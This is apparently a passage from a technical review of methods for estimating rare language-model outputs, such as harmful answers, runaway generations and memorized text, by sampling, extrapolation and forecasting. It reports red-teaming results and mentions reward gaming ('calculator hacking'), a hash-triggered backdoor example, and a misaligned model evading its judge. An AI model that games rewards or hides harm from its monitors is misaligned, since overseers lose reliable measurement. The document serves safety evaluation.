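The effective sample size is 200 when 200 hits have equal importance weights. If one hit carries half of the total weight, and therefore contributes half of the estimate, while the other 199 share the rest equally, the effective sample size drops to about 4. The 200 hits are then about as informative as four equally weighted ones.

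Yang and colleagues split the error into one part due to the scarcity of hits and another due to uneven importance weights. Their formula can be rearranged as

relative standard error = √[(1 ÷ (r × e) − 1) ÷ N]

where r is the proposal's hit rate and e is the effective sample size as a share of the number of hits. In the example, r is 0.2 and N is 1,000. With equal importance weights, e is 1 and the error is 6%. With an effective sample size of 4 out of 200, e is 0.02 and the error is 50%.

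An evaluator can see this problem in the data, but can't see a worse one. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in two ways. One reply in a million is a plain list of instructions, and nine in a million put the same instructions into a story, so the true rate is again 1 in 100,000. The proposal produces the list 20% of the time but the story once in 10 million.

In nearly every run of 1,000 outputs, the evaluator sees about 200 lists and no stories. The importance weights are even and the effective sample size is 200. The estimate is 1 in a million with a standard error of 6%, but the true probability is ten times higher. About once in 10,000 runs, a story appears, and its importance weight of 90 raises the estimate to 9%, which is 9,000 times too high. These errors cancel exactly when averaged over all possible runs, although practically no single run gives the right answer.

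A high effective sample size therefore doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. Yang and colleagues point out that if the proposal never produces some of the hits, the true unevenness of the weights can be arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high. Drawing half of the outputs from the original model keeps every importance weight at or below 2, which prevents the wild overestimate, but a run of 1,000 outputs would still miss the stories more than 99% of the time. Repeating the estimate with a proposal built in a different way is more informative, because two such proposals are less likely to miss the same outputs.

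### Harmful answers from five chat models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Rico Angell and other researchers, first used direct sampling to find out how much is missed by testing only one answer per request. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and added no wording meant to get around safeguards. Each model answered each request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the judge rated at least one answer harmful.

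| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B when each request got only a few answers, but Qwen looked safer after about 1,000 answers per request. The ranking of Pythia and GPT-Neo on the Enron emails similarly reversed when sampling replaced the greedy test.

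Angell and colleagues then estimated the rate for each request by importance sampling, drawing outputs from a modified copy of the model that refused less often. A stronger modification produced more hits but made the importance weights less even, because the copy differed more from the original. They therefore tried a range of strengths on a tenth of the requests and used the best setting for all of them. They also kept the copy close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the opening tokens.

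The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method worked similarly for two other behaviors, flattering the user and making up facts, and it helped most when the behavior was rarest.

This comparison excluded requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, which were 26% of the requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for Olmo 3 7B. It therefore supports the method only for rates down to about 1 in 10,000, and even there the reference values are rough. If 10 of 10,000 direct samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.05% to 0.18%.

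Some of the published estimates are far below that range. For one request, about making a person feel inferior, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5 7B. These models may be that unlikely to comply, or the proposal may have missed the way they would comply. Checking the Phi-4 figure by direct sampling would take hundreds of billions of answers.

Angell and colleagues also give the formula for reasoning models, where the importance weight covers both the reasoning and the answer, but they did not test it.

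### Events as rare as one in a billion

To check whether importance sampling works at much lower rates, researchers need rare events with known probabilities. Yang and colleagues used the token shortcut to collect 319 such events, mostly the appearance of a particular token within 10 to 50 tokens of output, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters.

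Their proposal is also a modified copy of the model, but they train it, rewarding it for moving toward the event and penalizing it for moving away from the original model. With GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, they needed about 1,100 outputs of 50 tokens for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million outputs. Including the training of the proposal, the advantage was still roughly 950-fold.

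That training makes the method a poor choice for more common events. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, the whole procedure took about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling.

The gains also shrank when an event could happen in more ways. Yang and colleagues tested sets of three words that had to appear either in a fixed order or in any order. For the rarest events, the proposal cut the number of outputs needed by a factor of 2,090 when the order was fixed and 196 when it wasn't. Including training, it cut computing by factors of 35 and 11. The gains may be smaller still for harmful answers, which can take many more forms.

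The tests were also favorable because the researchers could reward the proposal directly for making the target token more probable. An evaluator studying harmful answers would have to find a measurable quantity that rises as the model gets closer to writing one. If that quantity covers only some kinds of harmful answer, the proposal will undersample the others and the estimate will be too low.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

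All the methods so far draw outputs from an altered model. Weighted ensemble sampling, which comes from the simulation of molecules, uses only the original model and spends more of its effort on partial texts that look promising. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it to text. (This is a third Liu, after those who led the deletion experiments and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.) The procedure is:

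1. Start N texts from the same prompt and give each an equal share of the probability, 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every text by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial texts into groups according to how likely they seem to end in the target.
4. Give every group the same number of texts. In a small group, this means copying some of them, which is called splitting. In a large group, it means dropping some, which is called merging. Each new text is a copy of one chosen at random, with a chance proportional to its share. The texts in a group then divide the group's total share equally.
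5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are complete. Add up the shares of those the judge accepts.

Suppose there are 100 partial texts with a share of 1% each, and two of them look promising. After step 4 there are 50 promising texts with a share of 0.04% each and 50 ordinary ones with 1.96% each. The method now has 50 promising texts that could end in the target instead of two, but each one that does adds only 0.04% to the estimate, compared with 1% under direct sampling.

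The estimate is right on average however the evaluator forms the groups. Consider a text with share w in a group with total share W that will contain n texts. Each of the n new texts is a copy of it with probability w ÷ W and has a share of W ÷ n, so on average its copies hold

n × (w ÷ W) × (W ÷ n) = w

Copying and dropping therefore keep each partial text's share the same on average, and the original model writes all the continuations, so bad groups waste computation but do not bias the result.

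Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also copies and drops partial texts, but it adds a trained function, the twist, that predicts from a partial text how likely the finished text is to be a hit. The method uses this prediction to favor next tokens that are more likely to lead to a hit, and the importance weights correct for this change in sampling. To train the twist for a yes-or-no event, an evaluator needs examples of the event, which are hard to get when the event is rare.

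Liu and colleagues compared these methods on toxic continuations of a children's story, using a model with 33 million parameters. They ran each method 40 times with 14,336 outputs per run. Direct sampling of about a million outputs had given a reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000. The first row shows the expected result of direct sampling with 14,336 outputs, calculated with the binomial formula. The estimates and standard deviations are per 100,000.

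| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (expected) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by the judge's score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, best setting | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

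The best setting groups early partial texts by the model's internal activity and later ones by the judge's score. Using the judge's score alone works less well because the first few words of a story contain little information for the judge to score.

Even the best setting only halves, roughly, the number of outputs that direct sampling would need for the same variance, and its standard deviation is larger than the rate itself. Liu and colleagues report such gains only for their own method. By the same calculation, direct sampling would need about 0.5 times as many outputs as twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 0.6 times as many as Angell and colleagues' method, so both varied more than direct sampling in this test. However, both methods rarely return zero, while direct sampling would return zero in five runs out of six.

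The data are too noisy to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their best settings beat both rivals. They draw this conclusion because their average estimates are closer to the reference, but the reference is based on only about 13 hits, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000. Every average in the table is compatible with some value in that range.

The random groups had the highest effective sample size in the comparison, 4,085, although more than nine in ten of their runs found no target outputs. The method had barely shifted its sampling toward the target, so the importance weights were even and the effective sample size was high.

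For harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, weighted ensemble sampling gave estimates closer to the reference than the other two methods did in all three published categories. But in two categories the rate was around 3%, high enough for direct sampling to give equally stable estimates with the same 1,024 outputs. Weighted ensemble sampling had a clear advantage only for requests about illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%, and that result comes from five runs.

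### Transition path sampling

Another method borrowed from physics edits whole texts. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a finished output, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They keep the new version if it scores higher on the quantity of interest, and only sometimes if it scores lower. Repeating this many times produces outputs with extreme scores. They run the process with ten strengths of preference for high scores and ten for low ones, then combine all the outputs and reweight them to recover the outputs' original probabilities.

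Dorman and colleagues tested transition path sampling on a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often the model writes text that is hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens each, transition path sampling reached much rarer outputs than direct sampling did. Doubling the length of the runs still changed the estimates for the rarest outputs, in some cases by nearly their full size. The researchers think these estimates are likely to be right to the order of magnitude.

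The method needs only outputs, not token probabilities, as long as the system will continue a text from where the evaluator cuts it. But it needs a score that rises gradually, because a yes-or-no judge scores every miss the same and so can't guide the search toward a first hit. Yang and colleagues tested transition path sampling on their token events with slightly more computing than their own method used, and it found no hits for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

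### PosteriorBench

Each of these methods did well in tests that its own developers designed. PosteriorBench, the benchmark by Xun and colleagues, compares many ways of building a proposal on the same 21 tasks. Each task pairs a user's prompt with a simple feature of the output, such as a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. These features occur at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The benchmark measures how closely a proposal's hits resemble genuine hits from the billion stored responses.

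No method gave accurate estimates with little compute. System prompts and direct changes to the model's internal activity needed little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on genuine examples overtook them only after about a million runs. None of the more elaborate training methods, including the one used to train the twists in twisted sequential Monte Carlo, did better overall than this simple fine-tuning.

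Fine-tuning takes so much computation that it is largely pointless if the aim is a single estimate. In one task, the model swore in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies to a question about slang, and building a good proposal took 3.7 million model runs. That many ordinary replies would include about 200 with swearing, enough to measure the rate directly to within 7%.

Changing the model's internal activity sometimes produced hits that were gibberish containing a swear word. The original model almost never writes such text, so these hits are of little help in estimating how often it swears in ordinary sentences. Xun and colleagues found that proposals whose hits were closer to the genuine ones also gave more accurate probability estimates. Blending a proposal with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, improved every method they tried it on.

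They also tested two behaviors that only a language model can judge, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 50. Every method did worse on these, although the behaviors were not especially rare, with rates of 2 and 9 in 10,000. This is partly because the responses were longer, and the mismatch between two models adds up over the tokens. Real harmful answers are usually long and need a model to judge them, so the main benchmark probably makes the problem look easier than it is.

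### When the judge errs more often than the model

Everything above estimates how often the judge says yes. That rate has two sources:

measured rate = (true rate × share of true cases the judge catches) + (rate of all other outputs × judge's false-positive rate)

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate, and 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. The same judge would score well on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

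Missed cases do less damage to the estimate, since a judge that misses a tenth of the harmful answers lowers it by only a tenth. But if the judge systematically overlooks one kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves that kind out, just as it would if the proposal never produced it. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harm in forms that a judge fails to recognize.

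Importance sampling magnifies false positives. In the worked example, a true hit has an importance weight of about 1 in 20,000 because the proposal makes hits far more common. Ordinary answers are slightly less common in the proposal than in the original, so their weight is about 1.25. A single false flag on an ordinary answer therefore counts as much as 25,000 true hits, and in a run of 1,000 it would raise the estimate to more than 100 times the true rate. The large weight also makes the error easy to find, because an evaluator can check most of what the estimate depends on by reading the few flagged outputs with the largest weights.

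Testing the judge in advance is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below one in a million, a tenth of the true rate in this example, the evaluator would need to run it on about 3 million answers known to be harmless and get no false flags.

The count of requests with at least one harmful answer is also sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 answers to a single request, even if none is harmful. False flags probably don't explain most of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests put to Olmo 3 7B, so its false-positive rate on that model's answers must average well below one in 10,000. To account for the difference, it would have to err far more often on Llama's style of answer. Reading a sample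 of the flagged answers would show whether it does.

A method that searches for high scores will also find outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly. Dorman and colleagues measured reading difficulty with a formula based on the lengths of words and sentences. Some of the highest-scoring outputs were a single syllable repeated dozens of times, which the formula counted as one very long word. Their estimate of how often the model produced high-scoring outputs was accurate, but it included these outputs, which were not difficult prose.

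Xun and colleagues avoid judge errors in their main benchmark by using exact text rules, such as whether a certain swear word appears. These rules are narrow, though, so a reply full of other swear words doesn't count. When a judge gives a graded score, the rate also depends on the cutoff and is hard to interpret without it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, lowering the cutoff for toxic text from 5 to 3 raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000.

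Evaluators may want to rescore old outputs when a definition changes or a better judge becomes available. Outputs from direct or weighted ensemble sampling remain valid because the original model wrote them all. Reusing outputs from a proposal built for a narrower definition may give inaccurate estimates. When Liu and colleagues used outputs collected at the cutoff of 5 to estimate the rate at a cutoff of 3, their weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and from Angell and colleagues' method were about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted.

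## Estimating a rare output across many prompts

The estimates so far are for one fixed prompt. In real use the prompt varies, and an output can be rare because few prompts lead to it. Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed but point out that a deployed model's risk may instead be an average over many prompts. To estimate that average, an evaluator first has to specify which prompts to include and how common each one is.

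### Random prompts and small models

Wu and Hilton chose a version of the problem that they could check. They used greedy decoding, so only the prompt was random. They wrote eight recipes for generating random prompts of about 20 to 35 tokens and asked how often the model would output a given token next. One recipe puts random capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". Another draws English words at their usual frequencies. In every recipe, each token is drawn independently of the others.

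The models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than any commercial model. For each model and recipe, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion (2³²) random prompts to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. With direct sampling on that many random prompts, the most common of these tokens has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and the rarest has a 0.007% chance.

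### Two methods that look for triggering prompts

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, this time with a proposal distribution over prompts. They build the proposal in different ways:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's score on average. It then makes the helpful tokens more common. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens of the prompt are the same.
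- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) starts from a random prompt and changes one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes prompts with high target scores more common, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together. Wu and Hilton adapted it from the gradient-guided search for prompts.

Both methods have to find real prompts that trigger the output. If they find none, their estimate is zero.

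### Two methods that extrapolate from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random prompts, record its internal activity and extrapolate from it to estimate how often the model would produce the rare output. They can give an estimate even if none of those prompts produces it. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation.

The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target token's score falls short of the top score on each prompt. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and estimates how often the gap would close. If the average gap were five standard deviations, for example, a bell curve would put the probability at about 3 in 10 million. (Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted formula.)

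Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) starts from each prompt's activation, the list of 512 numbers from which these models compute every token's score. It splits the activation into a first part along a direction that matters for the target and a second part containing everything else. It then combines every prompt's first part with every prompt's second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

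Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one prompt out of 10,000. If the parts are independent, the true probability is 1 in 100 million. Among 65,536 prompts, about 6.6 have an unusual first part and about 6.6 have an unusual second part, but almost never does a single prompt have both. Combining every first part with every second part gives 6.6 × 6.6, or about 43, successes among 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the true probability.

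The gain disappears if the parts are not independent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its estimates improved but then leveled off, and were still less accurate than the importance samplers' estimates. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

### How the four methods ranked

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = truth ÷ estimate − ln(truth ÷ estimate) − 1

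A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. Estimates that are always about four times too low, or always about 11 times too high, have a loss of 1.5. The table gives the average loss over the eight recipes. The first row shows the lowest loss possible when every token gets the same estimate, which is roughly what direct sampling amounts to here.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
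| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers did best on average. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The ranking also varied between recipes, and QLD beat MHIS on random Spanish text with the four-layer model.

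### A probability without an example

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because searching can fail completely. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that gives a chosen output would take an impossible amount of computing, so any method that has to find one will estimate the probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate without a search, because the bits behave like coin flips, which gives a chosen output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

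This estimate is based on how the function works, and it does not show whether a triggering input exists. If the prompt distribution contained only a billion equally likely prompts, the true probability would be either zero or at least one in a billion. 10⁻⁷⁷ would then be a reasonable expectation for someone who cannot find out whether any of those prompts is a trigger.

Suppose somebody builds a model to output a target text whenever the prompt's hash matches a stored value, and they know a matching prompt. They could get the text every time, but anyone else searching for such a prompt would almost certainly fail. An estimate of the text's probability over random prompts would correctly be tiny.

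### Multilevel splitting

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu (July 2026), uses the same models, recipes and target tokens. Its method also works on activations, but it reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Record the activations for 65,536 random prompts and use them to set up an approximate distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu use one that allows more extreme values than a bell curve does.
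2. Start with 2,000 activations. Score each by the target token's lead over its strongest competitor. The score is negative while another token is ahead.
3. Set a threshold that 40% of the activations reach. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy around at random, keeping it above the threshold and typical of the approximate distribution in other respects.
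5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, where the target token takes the lead. Multiply together the shares that passed.

Twenty stages, each with a 40% pass rate, give a probability of 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. We only have to measure a share of about 40% at each stage, so we never have to observe an event that rare.

Weighted ensemble sampling also copies promising candidates, but its candidates are partial texts that the model wrote. Here the candidates are lists of numbers, and some lists may not correspond to any prompt, so the result can't serve as evidence of extraction. The estimate also depends on the approximate distribution, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some very low estimates, mostly for random hexadecimal strings, to that distribution's poor fit.

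### Why estimates of zero matter

The Itakura–Saito loss divides by the estimate, so an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Importance samplers often return zero for the rarest tokens. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula that replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. They chose the formula's constants using the true probabilities. An evaluator with a real model does not know the true probabilities, so they can't make this adjustment.

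Parulekar and Liu instead changed the loss so that an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty, and scored the estimates without adjusting them. In one comparison, with the four-layer model and random words from Python code, MHIS had a loss of 1,167 and ITGIS 561, against 91 for QLD and 13 for multilevel splitting. MHIS and ITGIS, the two importance samplers, had led Wu and Hilton's ranking, but under the new loss they came last in most of the published comparisons. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

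The choice between QLD and multilevel splitting depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates. An estimate 100 times too low has a loss of 94, while one 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6. QLD did better under this loss because its estimates tend to be too high. When Parulekar and Liu penalized both errors about equally, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

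A developer worried about a catastrophic output may therefore prefer QLD and accept some false alarms. But QLD's estimates are usually, not always, too high, so they are not upper bounds. All the methods are also imprecise for individual tokens. The spread of their errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 4 to more than 1,000. Some of the apparent error comes from the reference values, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

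### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues take the elicitation probability of each test query and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. Even if no test query has produced the output, these probabilities show how likely each query was to produce it.

The forecast works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Higher scores mean higher probabilities.
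3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the fraction of all queries that score at least as high as each one. For the i-th highest, this is i ÷ (m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln(fraction) = a × score + b.
5. For a deployment with n queries, set the fraction to 1/n and solve for the score. Convert it back to a probability, which is the forecast for the riskiest query.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It predicts that the highest values from many different distributions follow the same few patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which is one of them.

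The forecast is easier to follow if we write each probability as 10⁻ᵈ. A straight line then means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides d by the same factor. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent d has gone from 6 to 4, so the factor is 1.5. Continuing the line gives:

| Number of queries | d | Forecast for the riskiest query |
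|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 45% |

No query in the test came close to producing the output reliably, but one query in a billion is forecast to produce it almost half the time. With a million queries, the chance that at least one produces the output is about 70%. The riskiest query contributes only 6.5%, and thousands of less risky ones contribute the rest.

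Small errors in the test become larger errors in the forecast. If the value for one query in 1,000 were about a third as large (10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴), the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 1.3%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used teacher forcing to compute the probability that the model under test would answer with one particular sentence.

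For the riskiest query, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests that many of the remaining forecasts were off by factors in the thousands. About a third of the forecasts were too low, and the rest were too high.

In a smaller test, they sampled full answers and checked them for a key term, which is closer to measuring whether an answer is useful. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues also made reliable forecasts for unseen queries from their importance-sampling estimates, although the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set.

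Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean generating and testing a billion queries. The last row of the table above extrapolates by a factor of a million.

### When the test lacks a kind of query

The forecast is also reliable only if the test queries include the riskiest kinds. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that produces the output half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none. The line may fit the test perfectly and forecast 6.5% for a million queries, but those queries would include about ten of the unusual kind, which alone would produce the output about five times.

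Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found errors in this direction with real prompts. Using chatbot users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They had split the prompts at random, so a change in users does not explain the low forecasts.

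Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the squared error to about a third. The method could help a developer who is still training a model, but not an outsider who wants to test the model as it is.

Users can also change after the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they don't. We can limit the effect on the average rate if we know how much more common any prompt could become. If no prompt is more than c times as common in real use as in the test distribution, then

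rate in use ≤ c × rate in the test distribution

This follows because each prompt's contribution to the rate grows by at most a factor of c. For ordinary users c may be small. But if a phrase made up one in a million test prompts, and people share it until it makes up one in a hundred real ones, c is at least 10,000.

### Real conversations as the test set

A developer can use records of its own users' conversations instead of inventing a prompt distribution. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for several GPT-5 models. OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI judge then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of bad behavior. After release, OpenAI ran the same judge on real replies to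 check the forecasts based on these counts.

They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for one way the model games its training rewards. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

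Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mostly to differences between the test setup and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users wrote. Without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is good evidence that ordinary prompts change little between releases a few months apart. It is weaker evidence about prompts from people trying to extract a text, and the data excluded business accounts, temporary chats and outside developers' use.

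This is direct sampling, so it can't measure very rare events. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's tests are about 30,000 times rarer than that.

### Runaway answers from commercial models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, by Elsayed Eshra and other researchers (September 2026), estimates how often a model's answer runs to at least 20,000 tokens or repeats itself almost endlessly. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial systems.

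To make each prompt, the program draws 200 random numbers, and a formula converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small second model called the surrogate. The tokens need not form a sentence. The program then uses multilevel splitting again, this time on prompts instead of activations. It keeps the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, slightly changes their underlying numbers, and repeats the process with the new prompts.

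For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the threshold for the longest 10% of answers rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. At the last stage, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 answers, and directly sampling the same number would be expected to find only about one that long. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of these cases, the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

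With the same surrogate, the estimates for answers of this length ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning across ten open models. But changing the surrogate changed a model's estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For another Nemotron model, Nano 9B, it fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. Each figure describes a different set of prompts, so neither is wrong. Eshra and colleagues say their results are suitable for comparing models on the same prompts but do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

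The researchers compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases, and the averages agreed. All the estimates are above 1 in 10,000, and the researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The method also benefits from a score that rises gradually, as length does, since a 5,000-token answer is a step toward a 20,000-token one. An evaluator could use the method to look for a known text by scoring each answer on the length of its longest match with that text, but this would help only if some prompts produce partial copies.

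### From one token to a long text

The only results here for events as rare as one in a billion are for single tokens, random prompts and models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their findings hold for modern models. Wu and Hilton add that a developer could filter out a single unwanted token, and that the outputs people worry about are much longer.

The activation methods do not extend easily to long texts. They work with the activation behind one token, and a 50-token text needs 50 correct tokens in a row. Suppose one prompt in a million leads a model to recite a memorized passage, and no other prompt produces any of its tokens in the right place. Each token then has a one-in-a-million probability of appearing in its place. Multiplying the 50 probabilities as if they were independent gives 10⁻³⁰⁰, but the true probability of the whole passage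 is still one in a million. The estimate is far too low because the first few tokens of a memorized text nearly guarantee the rest.

Jones and colleagues' method extends more easily, because an evaluator with the weights can use teacher forcing to compute the probability of a text of any length after each of thousands of prompts. But the forecast is likely to fail for memorized text. The prompts most likely to make a model reproduce a novel are passages from the novel itself, and a test set of ordinary requests may contain none of them.

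If some rare prompts are likely to produce the text, the evaluator can test them separately and multiply their average generation probability by their share of all prompts. For example, if one prompt in 10 million is the opening of a book, and the model continues it correctly 90% of the time, these prompts contribute 9 in 100 million to the overall rate. The evaluator can measure the 90% precisely, but has to get the one in 10 million from records of real use or an assumption about users.

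## What a failed search can and cannot show

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive text even once, that proves its weights contain the text, provided that the prompt didn't supply it and the evaluator has ruled out chance. Failures on other attempts don't undo that proof. A failed search is harder to interpret. The weights may not contain the text, or the evaluator may have used the wrong prompts, made too few attempts, or chosen a decoding rule that excluded the text or a matching rule that missed a success.

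Cooper and colleagues make no claim either way about a passage that falls short of their threshold for memorization. Their conformal test limits how often an evaluator wrongly claims memorization, but not how often the evaluator misses it. A failed search can still support a limited claim that the text is absent, if the evaluator can say what the search covered and how likely it was to find the text.

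### The rule of three

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. When an evaluator sees only failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

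With no success in 10,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3 in 10,000. If p were any higher, 10,000 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound after n straight failures is 4.6 ÷ n. The Clopper–Pearson bound also works when some attempts succeed. For example, one success in 10,000 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7 in 10,000.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives only an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

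Even a low upper limit on how often the model produces the text allows many occurrences in a widely used service. The table assumes that the service is used a million times a day and that the test attempts are a fair sample of those uses.

| Attempts without success | 95% upper bound | Occurrences it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
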